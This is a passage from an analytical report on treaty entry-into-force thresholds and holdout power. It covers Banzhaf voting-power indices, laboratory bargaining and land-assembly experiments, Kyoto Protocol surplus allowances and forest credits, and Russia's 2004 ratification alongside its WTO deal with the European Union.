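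The last two columns nevertheless overstate the danger. At 65 per cent, the slack is 35 percentage points, and the United States and China together account for 33.3, so even the two of them could not block a treaty that everyone else ratified. The American power to prevent still rounds to 1 because the index assumes that half the parties stay out on average. Few coalitions then reach 65 per cent, and nearly all that do include the United States and would fail without it. A value just below 1 can therefore describe a country well short of a veto, like the United States here, or one that almost has a veto, like Japan in 2001. Comparing the country's share with the slack distinguishes the two cases.

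Under a named-state requirement, only the full list of states reaches the threshold, so each state on it is critical in exactly one coalition and all have the same power, whatever their size. Wegner (2013), in *Voting Power in Environmental Policy Making*, makes the same point about the climate convention's own decisions, which require unanimity and so give all parties equal power unless one counts groups of countries as blocs.

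The nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by all 44 listed states, so each has a normalized Banzhaf index of 1/44, or about 2.3 per cent. The absolute index is about one in nine trillion, the chance that the other 43 would all ratify if each tossed a coin. Both figures are low, yet each state has a complete veto, and its power to prevent action is 1. The equal division of power is therefore a poor guide to whether holdouts are a danger. States that are not on the list have no power over entry into force.

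### The dispute over preferences

These calculations all ignore what governments want. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, therefore reject using the indices to study the Union's decisions. They argue that the indices either ignore preferences or include them in ways that give unstable and misleading results, and that the indices cannot represent strategic features of the procedure, such as who controls the agenda.

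Garrett and Tsebelis asked why four Mediterranean governments would form a bloc that made them weaker. The governments' normalized Banzhaf indices added up to about 0.32, but the bloc's index would be 0.247. Felsenthal and Machover replied that these figures are relative probabilities of being decisive, not shares of a prize. The bloc's absolute probability of being decisive would be 0.355, higher than the sum of the four separate probabilities, and its members may not mind if others also gain influence. Felsenthal and Machover added that such sums mean little anyway, because more than one government can be decisive at the same time.

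The main defence of the indices is that they leave out politics on purpose. In Felsenthal and Machover's account, a voter's influence in this sense depends only on the structure of the rule, and it is of interest even when nobody knows how the members will vote. People who draft a threshold often don't know this, since the clause may have to last through several changes of government. In a rejoinder, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis object to defenders of the indices modelling such uncertainty by spreading outcomes evenly over all possible states of the world.

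The objection about procedure is the weaker of the two for treaty thresholds, because the text is usually settled by the time ratification begins and each government only has to accept or refuse it. Governments can still bargain over side payments and unfinished details, as they did after Kyoto.

The objection about preferences is harder to answer. The Banzhaf index assumes that each state decides independently, but negotiators adopt a threshold to make each state's commitment depend on the others'. The index also leaves out what negotiators may know about who is likely to refuse, though one can add this by changing the probabilities. In the three-state example, C is decisive if A ratifies and B does not. If A is 90 per cent likely to ratify and B only 10 per cent, C is decisive 81 per cent of the time, not 25. If B's chance is also 90 per cent, the figure falls to 9 per cent. The adjusted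 calculation is more relevant, but its result depends almost entirely on a forecast about B, the kind of instability that Garrett and Tsebelis criticise.

Instead of forecasting, negotiators can remove one party at a time and recalculate the slack. For Kyoto, with the European Union counted as one party, this takes a few minutes using the official shares. Only a refusal by the United States, Russia or the Union gives another party a veto. The test does not measure how likely a refusal is or what the remaining countries would have to offer, but negotiators could have used it in December 1997 to see that if the United States refused, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia.

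## Laboratory experiments on minimum participation and holding out

Voting power indices do not account for what governments want, and most of the bargaining models assume that each government wants only its own material gain. Economists can test that assumption in a laboratory, where they set the payoffs and people play for money. The players, often students, decide within minutes and have no parliament to consult and no other issues to trade, so their refusals cannot come from a slow legislature or an unrelated dispute, as a government's can. This makes the reasons for a refusal easier to identify, but it leaves out much of how governments bargain.

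### Choosing a threshold and then joining

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, used a procedure close to that of a treaty. They put 72 people into groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, the players first voted on how many members an agreement would need, and the number with the most votes was adopted. They then had a minute to join or refuse. Everyone could see how many others had joined or refused so far, so players knew when the agreement depended on them. If enough players joined, each member paid 10 for a contribution that benefited the whole group; otherwise, nobody paid.

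In half the groups, all six contributions had value, so the group earned most if everyone joined. In the other half, only the first three contributions had value, so the group earned most if three players joined and the other three free-rode. The payoffs below are for groups in which each valuable contribution gave every player 4.5.

| Contributions with value | Outcome | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | Group total |
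|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either case | No agreement | – | 10 | 60 |
| All six | Six join | 27 | – | 162 |
| First three only | Three join | 13.5 | 23.5 | 111 |
| First three only | Six join | 13.5 | – | 81 |

When efficiency required all six players to join, the groups chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 rounds. All six joined in 82 of those rounds, as the models predict when every player is pivotal. Including the rounds with lower thresholds, agreements formed 85 per cent of the time, and the groups captured about 80 per cent of the possible gain. Agreements without a threshold have done worse. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that few players joined a coalition whose members had to act fully in their joint interest. The payoffs differed between the two experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

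Players behaved very differently when the efficient agreement left some of them out. Agreements formed in only 47.5 per cent of rounds, and the groups captured about a third of the possible gain. They chose a threshold of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but an agreement followed in only 28 of those, even though each member would have earned 13.5 instead of 10. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for the threshold of three, and in another 11 that player had voted for a higher one. A pivotal player who refused to join gave up 3.5 and reduced the payoff of each of the three free riders by 13.5.

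McEvoy and colleagues explain this by a dislike of earning less than others. In the model they use, a player's satisfaction falls in proportion to the average amount by which the other players are ahead. A member of a three-player agreement earns 10 less than each of the three players outside it, which is an average gap of 6 across the five other players. Joining earns the player an extra 3.5, so they refuse if each unit of the average gap hurts as much as losing about 0.58 in money. Such a player may still vote for a threshold of three, hoping to be one of the free riders.

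Players who hope to free ride also have a reason to refuse early, because the first three to refuse leave the other three pivotal. In a related experiment, McEvoy found in *Not It* that players hurried to opt out when free riding paid more.

Half the groups had unequal payoffs, with each valuable contribution worth 5 to three players and 4 to the other three. Agreements formed slightly less often in these groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only three groups for each set of payoffs, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. One result does suggest that inequality mattered. When only three contributions had value but the group required all six players to join, agreements formed in all 12 such rounds with equal payoffs and in 10 of 19 with unequal ones.

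### Vetoes against free riders

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) reports an experiment in which players did not set a threshold in advance. Each member of a group of four had 20 points and first said whether he or she was willing to be bound to contribute all of them. The volunteers then voted on whether to go ahead, and any one of them could veto it. Players who had not volunteered stayed free to contribute nothing. Of the 164 subjects, 88 played this game for 20 rounds and 76 played without the option of binding themselves.

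Each contributed point gave every player 0.4 points in some groups and 0.65 in others. The volunteers bound themselves in 95 of 220 rounds at the lower return and in 132 of 220 at the higher one. Most of these agreements covered all four players. When all four volunteered, they bound themselves 69 per cent of the time at the lower return and 91 per cent at the higher. When only three volunteered, they did so 23 per cent of the time at the lower return and 37 per cent at the higher.

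At the lower return, an agreement among three players would have given each member about 23 points and the outsider 44, compared with 20 each if nobody contributed. But after an agreement failed, players still contributed about 4 points each on average, which left them with about 22.5. A volunteer who vetoed an agreement therefore gave up about one point, instead of the three they would have lost if contributions had stopped. At the higher return, the loss was about 5 points instead of 18, because voluntary contributions were larger. Subjects earned about €24 on average in a two-hour session, so little money depended on any one veto. Governments have far more at stake and may be less willing to give up a gain to deny others a larger one.

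A veto could also be a tactic, since the group would meet again and the free rider might give in. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, observed this in a similar game. After a veto in a group of four with three volunteers, the fourth player volunteered in the next round 45 per cent of the time. Tactics do not fully explain the vetoes, however, because in a 2015 version of the voting experiment players never met the same group twice and still often blocked profitable agreements that let others free ride.

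Detemple and Kosfeld were mainly interested in larger groups. They had 308 subjects play in groups of four, eight or twelve, and set the payoffs so that an agreement covering a given share of the group was equally profitable at every group size.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an agreement (%) | 39 | 15 | 11 |
| Rounds with volunteers in which everyone volunteered (%) | 37 | 12 | 2 |
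| Approval when everyone volunteered (%) | 61 | 86 | 60 (of 5 cases) |
| Approval when at least three quarters volunteered, but not all (%) | 44 | 11 | 13 |
| Groups with at least one player who always rejected such partial agreements (%) | 42 | 77 | 90 |

At every group size, about a fifth of players always rejected agreements that covered most but not all of the group, though they approved nearly every agreement that covered everyone. Players in larger groups were therefore no more hostile to free riders, but a partial agreement had more volunteers who could veto it. If each volunteer has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a partial agreement, three volunteers all accept about half the time, and eleven all accept only 9 per cent of the time. Vetoes were also less effective at getting free riders to volunteer in larger groups. In groups of eight and twelve, after a veto of an agreement that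 covered most of the group, a player who had stayed out volunteered in the next round only 28 per cent of the time.

The share of such people in a student sample cannot be used to estimate the share of governments that would behave the same way, but the arithmetic applies to any rule under which every participant must agree. A threshold that can be met without every state avoids this problem but lets some states free-ride, which these players objected to.

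### Sellers who hold out

Players in these games could refuse but could not ask for a side payment. In land assembly experiments, sellers can bargain over the price. A buyer wants several plots, which are worth more together than apart. If the buyer needs all of them, every seller is pivotal.

Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, compared six versions of this game. Holding out was common in all of them and on average raised the earnings of the players responding to offers. When the players had several rounds to bargain, both sides started with tougher positions than in a single round, but nearly all the deals eventually went through. Both sides took softer positions when delay cost them money.

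Swope, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl*, varied the number of sellers from one to four and found that the buyer earned less when there were more sellers. Charging for delay reduced holding out but also reduced the earnings of both buyers and sellers.

Outright failure was fairly rare in most of these experiments. Winn and McCarter (2016), in *Who's Holding Out?*, reviewed earlier studies and reported that between 0 and 41.4 per cent of land deals failed when the parties had several rounds to bargain, averaging 8.7 per cent. They caution that in most of these studies sellers gained nothing from keeping their land, so they could earn money only by obtaining a high price. A government that stays out of a treaty may prefer the status quo, which gives it a reason to refuse that these sellers did not have.

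Competition among sellers nearly eliminated the holdout problem. In one experiment that Winn and McCarter describe, a buyer needed two plots and could choose among three sellers, so no single seller was pivotal. All 64 groups reached a deal, on average in fewer than two of the ten possible rounds.

Winn and McCarter's own experiment had a buyer and two sellers, each of whom knew only what the land was worth to themselves. They report in the published version that delay and failed deals destroyed 18.8 per cent of the available gains. The sellers were only partly responsible. According to the 2016 working paper, sellers rejected a profitable offer in 22.6 per cent of cases, while 60 per cent of buyers' final offers were too low to maximise the buyers' own profit. A deal can therefore fail because the buyer offers too little, and a decisive state may likewise not ratify because the states that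 want the treaty offer it too little.

The experiment also compared two remedies. Giving the buyer the power to force a sale nearly ended strategic refusals, but Winn and McCarter found that 19.4 per cent of the gains were still lost. The parties spent money on disputes over the price, and some buyers took land that was worth more to its owners than to them. Letting the buyer purchase a less valuable plot elsewhere worked better. The loss fell to about 10 per cent, and sellers rejected profitable offers in only 6.7 per cent of cases. A smaller agreement without the holdout would give states a similar fallback.

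### Selling last and making deals conditional

In the five-state example, the last state could charge for joining because the other four had already committed. Swope, Wielgus and colleagues (2011), in *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem*, tested the related belief that sellers gain by bargaining last, and some of their results contradicted it. Sellers still bargained more aggressively when the buyer dealt with them one at a time. The experiment had only two sellers, who had complete information and lost nothing by waiting. It comes closer than the other land experiments to the case of a single decisive state facing others that have already ratified, but it is weak evidence about a government whose true preferences are unknown.

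A buyer who deals with sellers one at a time also risks paying for several plots and then failing to get the last one. A contingent contract removes this risk because no sale becomes final until every seller has agreed. A treaty's threshold does much the same for early ratifiers.

In *Holdout*, Collins and Isaac (2012) studied contingent contracts, which protect a buyer from being left with a useless set of plots. In their game, one buyer and four sellers negotiated by computer chat for up to twelve minutes at a time. Holding out reliably caused large losses and prevented deals that would have benefited everyone. Contingent contracts had no significant effect on how much the buyer earned, so this protection did not noticeably weaken the sellers' bargaining position. Sellers discussed joint strategies more often under these contracts, including who should sell last. Collins and Isaac suggest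 that sellers may have been readier to act together because they could share the earnings more equally.

Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas added a bonus to such contracts. Owners who agreed to sell received the bonus if the deal failed because too few others agreed. In the second half of the sessions, groups with the bonus reached the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without it, and total sales were 35 per cent higher.

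The five-state example shows why this can work. With a threshold of four, a state that expects the treaty to fail gets 0 whether or not it ratifies. A bonus of 0.5 for ratifying a treaty that fails gives it a reason to ratify, so the states no longer all stay out just because each expects the others to. The experiment had a similar structure, because an owner who stayed out could earn more if enough others sold.

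The bonus would do less to stop a lone pivotal state from holding out. If that state ratifies, the treaty succeeds and nobody receives a bonus. If it refuses, only the others receive one, so the bonus doesn't change its own payoffs. If the states that want the treaty also finance the bonuses, the pivotal state's refusal costs them more, and it may be able to demand more for ratifying.

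## Surplus emission allowances and forest credits as payments inside the Kyoto Protocol

Governments rarely pay one another openly to ratify a treaty. The Kyoto Protocol made a less visible side payment possible, because it created rights to emit greenhouse gases and divided them among the industrialized countries. In 1997 Russia and Ukraine received more of these rights than they were likely to use. In 2001, after the American withdrawal, Russia, Japan and Canada obtained additional rights by counting the carbon their forests absorb.

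### How a freeze became a surplus

Each industrialized country received allowances for the years 2008 to 2012 equal to five times its annual target. If it emitted less, it could sell the rest to a country that had exceeded its own target. Russia and Ukraine only had to keep their emissions at the 1990 level, and by the late 1990s the collapse of Soviet industry had cut those emissions by roughly 30 per cent. They could therefore expect surplus allowances, which critics called "hot air", without acting to cut emissions.

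*The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001) puts Russia's 1990 emissions from fossil fuels at 650 million tonnes of carbon. (A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide.) If emissions had stayed 30 per cent below that level, at 455 million tonnes, Russia would have had 195 million tonnes to spare each year, or 975 million over the five-year commitment period. At $20 a tonne of carbon, that would have been worth $19.5 billion.

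The size of the surplus depended on how fast the Russian economy recovered. Across six scenarios, Victor and colleagues estimated Russia's five-year surplus at between 9 million tonnes, with rapid growth fuelled by coal, and 877 million tonnes, in their middle scenario. Ukraine's ranged from 3 million to 241 million tonnes. In the middle scenario, the two surpluses together were worth between $22 billion and $170 billion, depending on the price of an allowance. Even the lower figure came to more than $4 billion a year, when Russia earned about $10 billion a year from natural gas exports.

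Selling the surplus would not reduce emissions. If Japan bought 10 million tonnes of it, Japan could emit 10 million tonnes more without Russia emitting any less. The industrialized countries would still meet their combined target, but they would emit more than if the surplus had stayed unused.

### Concession or accident

The Protocol lists each country's target without giving reasons, so the text does not settle whether the surplus was a deliberate payment. Böhringer and Vogt describe it as "ceded" to Russia and Ukraine in the Kyoto deal, which implies a concession. The timing fits that reading, since Löschel and Zhang (2002) report in *The Economic and Environmental Implications of the US Repudiation* that emissions in the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe were already 20 to 46 per cent below their base-year levels by 1996, a year before Kyoto. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which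 had been part of the same Soviet economy as Russia, also received stricter targets of 8 per cent below their 1990 emissions.

On the other reading, the surplus was a by-product of the base year. The 1992 climate convention had already used 1990 as its reference point for industrialized countries, and many forecasters expected a quicker recovery. Victor and colleagues found that the few short-term projections available had consistently underestimated the depth of the recession. According to *Russia's Role in the Kyoto Protocol* (Bernard, Paltsev and colleagues, 2003), Russia projected in 1998 that its 2010 emissions would be 90 to 92 per cent of the 1990 level. That would have left a surplus of 52 to 65 million tonnes a year, a third or less of the 195 million calculated above.

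Negotiators knew that base years mattered. In 1996 they had let Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania use earlier base years, when emissions were 15 to 17 per cent higher than in 1990.

Under the Baltic states' target, Russia would have received allowances for 52 million fewer tonnes a year and would still have had a surplus of 143 million. The lenient percentage therefore explains about a quarter of the actual surplus of 195 million, and the base year explains the rest. Negotiators probably understood that Russia's target would cost it nothing, but they may not have foreseen how large a surplus it could sell.

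Even if the surplus was a deliberate concession, it is poor evidence of holdout leverage, because no country could block the Protocol alone in December 1997. The surplus did give Russia a reason to ratify, since the allowances would be worthless unless the Protocol entered into force.

### Forest credits after the American withdrawal

The forest credits are better evidence of leverage than the surplus allowances, because governments settled them when the Protocol could no longer enter into force without Russia and could barely do so without Japan. Growing forests absorb carbon, and several countries wanted to count this towards their emissions targets. The European Union had opposed counting it in the first commitment period, partly because much of the growth would happen anyway. The dispute was one reason the talks at The Hague failed in November 2000.

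At Bonn in July 2001, four months after the American withdrawal, the European Union gave way on forest credits. The chairman, Jan Pronk of the Netherlands, proposed a ceiling on each country's credits from managing existing forests, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–27 July 2001* (2001). UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001) lists the ceilings in millions of tonnes of carbon a year: 17.63 for Russia, 13 for Japan and 12 for Canada. The fifteen members of the European Union received only about 5.2 combined.

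Most ceilings followed a formula. Negotiators discounted the carbon uptake by 85 per cent, to remove growth that recent forest management had not caused, and applied a cap of 3 per cent of base-year emissions. But they also considered "national circumstances", including how hard a country would find it to meet its target. Rising Tide's *Summary of the Climate Change Agreement COP6.5 (BONN), 16th-23rd July 2001* (2001) notes that Japan's ceiling came to about 4 per cent of its base-year emissions. The general cap cannot explain that figure. Canada's ceiling equalled nearly a tenth of its 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

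Löschel and Zhang estimate that all the carbon credits for land and forests together reduced the cut Japan had to make in 2010 from 77 to 64 million tonnes, and Canada's from 47 to 32 million. Canada gained this much although it could not block the Protocol on its own. It bargained alongside Japan, Russia and Australia in a loose alliance called the Umbrella Group.

On 25 July, the day the conference formally adopted the Bonn deal, Russia asked for a footnote calling its figure of 17.63 million tonnes "preliminary", according to UNFCCC's *Proposal by the Russian Federation* (2001). In an October letter, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Buenos Aires Plan of Action* (2001), it requested 33 million tonnes and said that Russian experts had derived the number from national data.

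*Kyoto Negotiators Reach 11th-Hour Accord; Pact Ready for Ratification by Governments* (Lyman, 2001) reported that the European Union offered Russia 24.85 million tonnes at Marrakesh in November, and that other negotiators expected Russia to accept. A draft decision issued by the UNFCCC on 9 November gave Russia 25 million and explained in a footnote that this corrected an error in the Bonn text. The next day's version gave Russia 33 million, with almost the same footnote. The figure rose by 8 million overnight while the explanation barely changed, which suggests that the increase came more from bargaining than from correcting an error, although Russia may have had a sound case for more than 17.63 million. Lyman describes Russia's figure as the last point that negotiators settled.

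Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20 October* (2001) attributed Russia's success to "sheer belligerence". In its account, Russia, Japan, Canada and Australia repeatedly used ratification as leverage. They won concessions beyond forest credits. Japan, for example, obtained a faster way for a country to regain access to emissions trading after losing it for breaking the reporting rules. Lyman adds that Japan succeeded in postponing a decision on whether penalties for missing a target would be legally binding.

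### What the surplus was worth without an American buyer

The American withdrawal also removed the largest customer for Russia's allowances. Löschel and Zhang modelled the effect for 2010, estimating what successive emission cuts would cost each of seven regions. A region buys allowances as long as they are cheaper than its next cut, so these costs determine how many allowances buyers want at each price.

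If the United States had taken part, the buyers would have had to cut emissions by 812 million tonnes, while the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had surplus allowances for only 352 million. Allowances would have been scarce and would have sold for $41 a tonne. Without the United States, the buyers needed to cut only 298 million tonnes, which was less than the surplus. If the sellers had competed freely, they would have undercut one another until the price reached zero, and nobody would have reduced emissions.

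The sellers could avoid this by holding allowances back. The surplus cost them nothing to produce, so they would earn the most by restricting sales until a further 1 per cent cut in sales raised the price by only 1 per cent. If they acted together, they would sell 126 million tonnes at $66, for $8.3 billion. The buyers would cut the remaining 172 million tonnes of emissions at home.

| Case modelled for 2010 | Price per tonne of carbon | Net gain to the former Soviet Union ($ billion a year) | Actual emission cuts (million tonnes of carbon) |
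|---|---|---|---|
| United States in, free competition | $41 | 14.4 | 460 |
| United States out, free competition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United States out, only the former Soviet Union restricts sales | $36 | 3.6 | 140 |
| United States out, both regions restrict sales separately | $46 | 4.4 | 146 |
| United States out, both regions restrict sales together | $66 | 4.8 | 172 |

The last row assumes that the two regions share the extra profit from cooperating equally. This cartel would be hard to maintain because each member could earn more by quietly selling extra allowances while the others held back. Even if it held, the former Soviet Union would gain only a third of what it would have gained with the United States in the market. The US withdrawal therefore gave Russia more power over entry into force but reduced the value of its built-in payment.

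The forest credits lowered that value further. On Löschel and Zhang's figures, the remaining buyers had to cut 342 million tonnes before the credits and the surplus was 310 million, so allowances would still have been slightly scarce. The credits reduced the buyers' needs to 298 million and increased the surplus to 352 million. By helping Japan and Canada, the European Union thus weakened the market that was supposed to reward Russia. Böhringer and Vogt used a somewhat larger estimate of the surplus, which exceeded the buyers' needs even before the credits, so whether the credits pushed the surplus above those needs depends on the forecast.

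The credits were also worth much more to a buyer than to a seller with spare allowances. At the table's prices for restricted sales, 13 million tonnes would have saved Japan roughly $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion a year. In the model, the former Soviet Union would already leave about two thirds of its surplus unsold, so the additional 15 million tonnes or so a year that Russia gained at Marrakesh would bring it nothing before 2013. The increase could be valuable only if Russia saved allowances for a later period with higher prices, which the Protocol permitted.

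Other models also predicted a low allowance price and a strong incentive to withhold allowances from sale. *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol* found that the remaining countries could meet their combined target without the United States, and that Russia and Ukraine, as the dominant sellers, could raise the price. Bernard and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, the two countries would generally do best to sell about half their surplus, at $20 to $57 a tonne. They add that expensive allowances would make other countries burn less fuel, which would reduce Russia's income from oil and gas. Russia therefore had less reason to restrict sales than a country that exported only allowances.

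### What the concessions cost the climate

Böhringer and Vogt calculated how much the Protocol would reduce global emissions in 2010 from the level expected without it. The original Protocol, with the United States taking part and no trading, would have reduced them by 9.6 per cent. The American withdrawal lowered the reduction to 2.8 per cent, the forest credits to 2.3, and unrestricted trading to 0.7, even though the model assumed that the former Soviet Union would hold back allowances to raise the price.

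Most of the loss therefore came from the absence of the United States, a materially indispensable country. But the forest credits and trading removed three quarters of the reduction that remained. Had the United States been in the Protocol, they would still have lowered the reduction from 9.6 to 4.4 per cent.

Whether the concessions were worthwhile depends on whether Russia and Japan would have ratified without them. If both would have, the European Union gave up about 2 percentage points of global reductions unnecessarily. If either would have refused, the Protocol would not have entered into force, and even a 0.7 per cent reduction was a gain. The models cannot show which is true, because ratification is one of their assumptions.

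They also assume that countries would otherwise have met their targets by cutting emissions at home, whatever the cost. A government facing high costs might instead have missed its target or left the Protocol, so the 2 points are probably an upper estimate of what the concessions gave away.

### Where the surplus went

After the Protocol entered into force in 2005, much less of the surplus was sold than the models had predicted. Ukraine and several Central European governments sold allowances to Japan, Spain and other buyers, usually with a promise to spend the money on reducing emissions. Russia had the largest surplus but sold hardly any of it in this way. European companies could not use other governments' surplus allowances in the European Union's trading system, which excluded these allowances from a large part of the market. The recession that began in 2008 then reduced emissions and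 demand for allowances.

More of Russia's surplus reached the market through joint implementation, under which an investor received credits for a project that reduced emissions in another industrialized country. The host country created the credits by converting its own allowances. A country with no spare allowances had good reason to check that a project really reduced emissions, because it would otherwise have to make up the difference itself. Russia and Ukraine had enough surplus allowances to approve projects that reduced nothing and still meet their own targets.

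They issued most of the credits, many of them in 2012, when prices had collapsed. In a 2015 review for the Stockholm Environment Institute, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin judged that about three quarters of all joint implementation credits probably did not represent real reductions, and estimated that the credits may have allowed about 600 million tonnes of additional carbon dioxide emissions. That is about 33 million tonnes of carbon a year over the five years. Löschel and Zhang had expected other countries to use 158 million tonnes of surplus a year if only the former Soviet Union restricted sales. The damage was much smaller than the models had suggested, largely because so much of the surplus remained unsold.

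Russia still hoped to use its unsold surplus allowances after 2012. The Protocol let countries carry forward surplus allowances without limit, but it capped credits from joint implementation at 2.5 per cent of a country's original allowances and credits from projects in developing countries at another 2.5 per cent. Carbon Market Watch (2012) warned that even these capped credits could lower actual reductions by 2020 by about 6 per cent, and that a large carry-over of allowances would seriously weaken a second round of targets.

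At Doha in December 2012, governments agreed on such a round, to run until 2020, and restricted use of the old surplus. A country with a new target could keep its unused allowances in reserve, but could use them only if its emissions exceeded that target. It could buy other countries' reserves only up to 2 per cent of its original allowances, and the European Union, Japan, Australia and several others said they would not buy any. The governments also cancelled new allowances above a country's average emissions in 2008 to 2010, to prevent another surplus like Russia's. Russia objected, but it could not use its old allowances at all because it had refused to take on a second target.

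By the time Russia ratified in 2004, its officials had modest expectations. They estimated that Russian companies could attract $6 billion to $9 billion of investment in cutting emissions, according to the environmental group Bellona. The former Soviet Union could have expected a gain of that size in a single year with the United States in the market. The allowances Russia had held back for a better price became worthless, because their value depended on other governments accepting new targets and agreeing to buy.

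## Russia's 2004 ratification of Kyoto and the trade deal with the European Union

After the United States withdrew in March 2001, the Kyoto Protocol could not enter into force without Russia. Russia did not ratify until November 2004, less than six months after the European Union dropped a demand that had long held up Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Many observers concluded that Russia had traded its ratification for this concession, but officials on both sides denied it.

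### From promise to ratification

In April 2002 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would soon move ahead with the Protocol. Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov repeated the promise at the Johannesburg summit that September (Henry and Sundstrom 2007, *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*). At about the same time, Pravda quoted a deputy economy minister, Mukhamed Tsikanov, as saying Russia was "losing economic reasons to ratify" because of the American position (Buchner and Dall'Olio 2004, *Russia: The Long Road to Ratification*).

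Russia's signals remained unclear in 2003. At a climate conference in Moscow that autumn, Putin said that noble ideas should count for more than quick economic benefit, and joked that in a warmer climate Russians would spend less on fur coats. On 2 December his economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, announced that Russia could not ratify the Protocol "in its current form", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Will Not Sign the Kyoto Treaty*. According to Bellona, Tsikanov replied that Russia was "moving toward ratification", and Illarionov's office promptly contradicted him. Later that month, Kasyanov said in Tokyo that Russia was preparing to ratify, while Illarionov insisted that he himself spoke for Putin.

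Russia and the EU signed the trade deal at a summit in Moscow on 21 May 2004. Russia had warned beforehand that Kyoto would not be on the agenda, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). After the signing, Putin promised to speed up ratification but gave no date. Illarionov kept attacking the treaty. At a conference in the Russian Academy of Sciences, he accused the British government of using "bribes, blackmail and murder threats" to make Russia ratify, according to The Moscow Times' *Illarionov Attacks Britain, Vows to Bury Kyoto*.

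Parliament acted quickly once Putin asked it to. The Duma, the lower house, approved ratification on 22 October by 334 votes to 73, and the upper house followed within five days. Putin signed the law on 5 November. Later that month, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations handed the ratification document to Secretary-General Kofi Annan in Nairobi, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*. The Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

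### What each side gave

A country that wants to join the WTO must first reach agreement with each member that asks for trade concessions. The European Union, which accounted for more than half of Russia's trade, could therefore block Russia's application indefinitely. Because the Union also needed Russia to ratify the Protocol to bring it into force, each side could hold out.

The main dispute concerned natural gas. Russian industry paid $27 to $28 per thousand cubic metres, while Western European customers paid about $110 for Russian gas. The EU considered this an unfair subsidy to Russian producers and wanted Russia to raise its domestic price to world levels.

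In the deal, the Union dropped that demand. Russia agreed to raise the price for industrial users in stages, to between $37 and $42 by 2006 and between $49 and $57 by 2010. The European Commission described these increases as "in line with Russia's own energy strategy" in its announcement, reproduced in *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004). Russia also kept state-controlled Gazprom's monopoly on gas exports, and was given until 2013 to reform the fees it charged foreign airlines for flying over Siberia.

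In return for the Union's support, Russia agreed to limit its average tariffs to 7.6 per cent on industrial goods and 13 per cent on farm products, and to open service industries such as telecommunications and finance to foreign companies. The Economist (2004) called the result a "big win for Russia". Alexei Moiseyev, an economist at a Moscow investment bank, told Digges (2004) that Russia had given up only what it already planned to give up.

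Russia's promise to the Union on Kyoto left it a way out. Frontline's *A new beginning* (2004) reports that Putin said he still had concerns about Russia's obligations and that it was "not 100 per cent certain" that parliament would agree. One Moscow economist told the American broadcaster VOA he was surprised Russia did not have to ratify at once. But the Union could still put pressure on Russia, because Russia had to reach similar agreements with the United States, China and others before a working party of WTO members settled the final terms of entry.

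Russia also had to wait for its reward, membership of the WTO. The Economist expected Russia to have the necessary approvals by late 2005 or 2006 if all went well. Russia joined on 22 August 2012, according to the WTO's *Protocol on the Accession of the Russian Federation* (2012), more than seven years after the Kyoto Protocol entered into force.

### Whether the concession was cheap

Six weeks before the summit, the economist Åslund (2004), in *Kyoto could be Russia's ticket to Europe*, publicly proposed much the same exchange. He thought the Union's demand on gas was "on shaky ground". Russia argued that the demand went beyond WTO rules, and the Union had not deregulated its own gas market. There was also no real world price for gas, because high transport costs make prices vary from place to place. In his view, the Union could fairly ask only for a Russian price that covered all costs,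 clearer charges for using the pipelines, and perhaps the separation of pipelines from gas production.

If Åslund was right, the Union gave up a demand it had little prospect of winning. Yet he also called the exchange a "substantial concession" by the Union. Both judgements can be correct, because Russia could not join over the Union's objection even if the objection was weak in law. The Union could therefore lose little by dropping the demand while Russia gained a great deal. Issue linkage, in which a party makes its consent on one matter depend on concessions in another, works best in this situation.

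The Union also settled for less than Åslund had suggested. He proposed raising the gas price by about 20 per cent a year for five or six years, to between $67 and $84. The agreed range for 2010 works out at increases of 10 to 13 per cent a year. The comparison is rough, because Åslund was sketching a compromise rather than calculating the cost of producing gas, but it suggests that the Union gave up more than the unreasonable part of its demand.

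The concession was also bad for the climate. McLean and Stone point out in *The Kyoto Protocol: Two-Level Bargaining and European Integration* that raising domestic gas prices to world levels would have reduced Russia's emissions much more than joining the Protocol did. Russia's Kyoto target required no cuts, whereas higher gas prices would have given factories a reason to use less.

### The evidence of a link

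European officials suspected a link between ratification and trade well before the deal. Günter Verheugen, a member of the European Commission, told a German parliamentary hearing that Russia might be trying to get the Union to relax its trade demands in exchange for ratification. Down To Earth's *Kyoto salvation via WTO?* reports that he expected some movement in the first half of 2004. In May 2004 Sergei Yastrzhembsky, Russia's envoy to the Union, said that ratification would depend on whether others satisfied Russian interests in different areas, "for example, the WTO". After the signing, Putin said that the Union's concessions "cannot but have a positive effect" on Russia's attitude to ratification.

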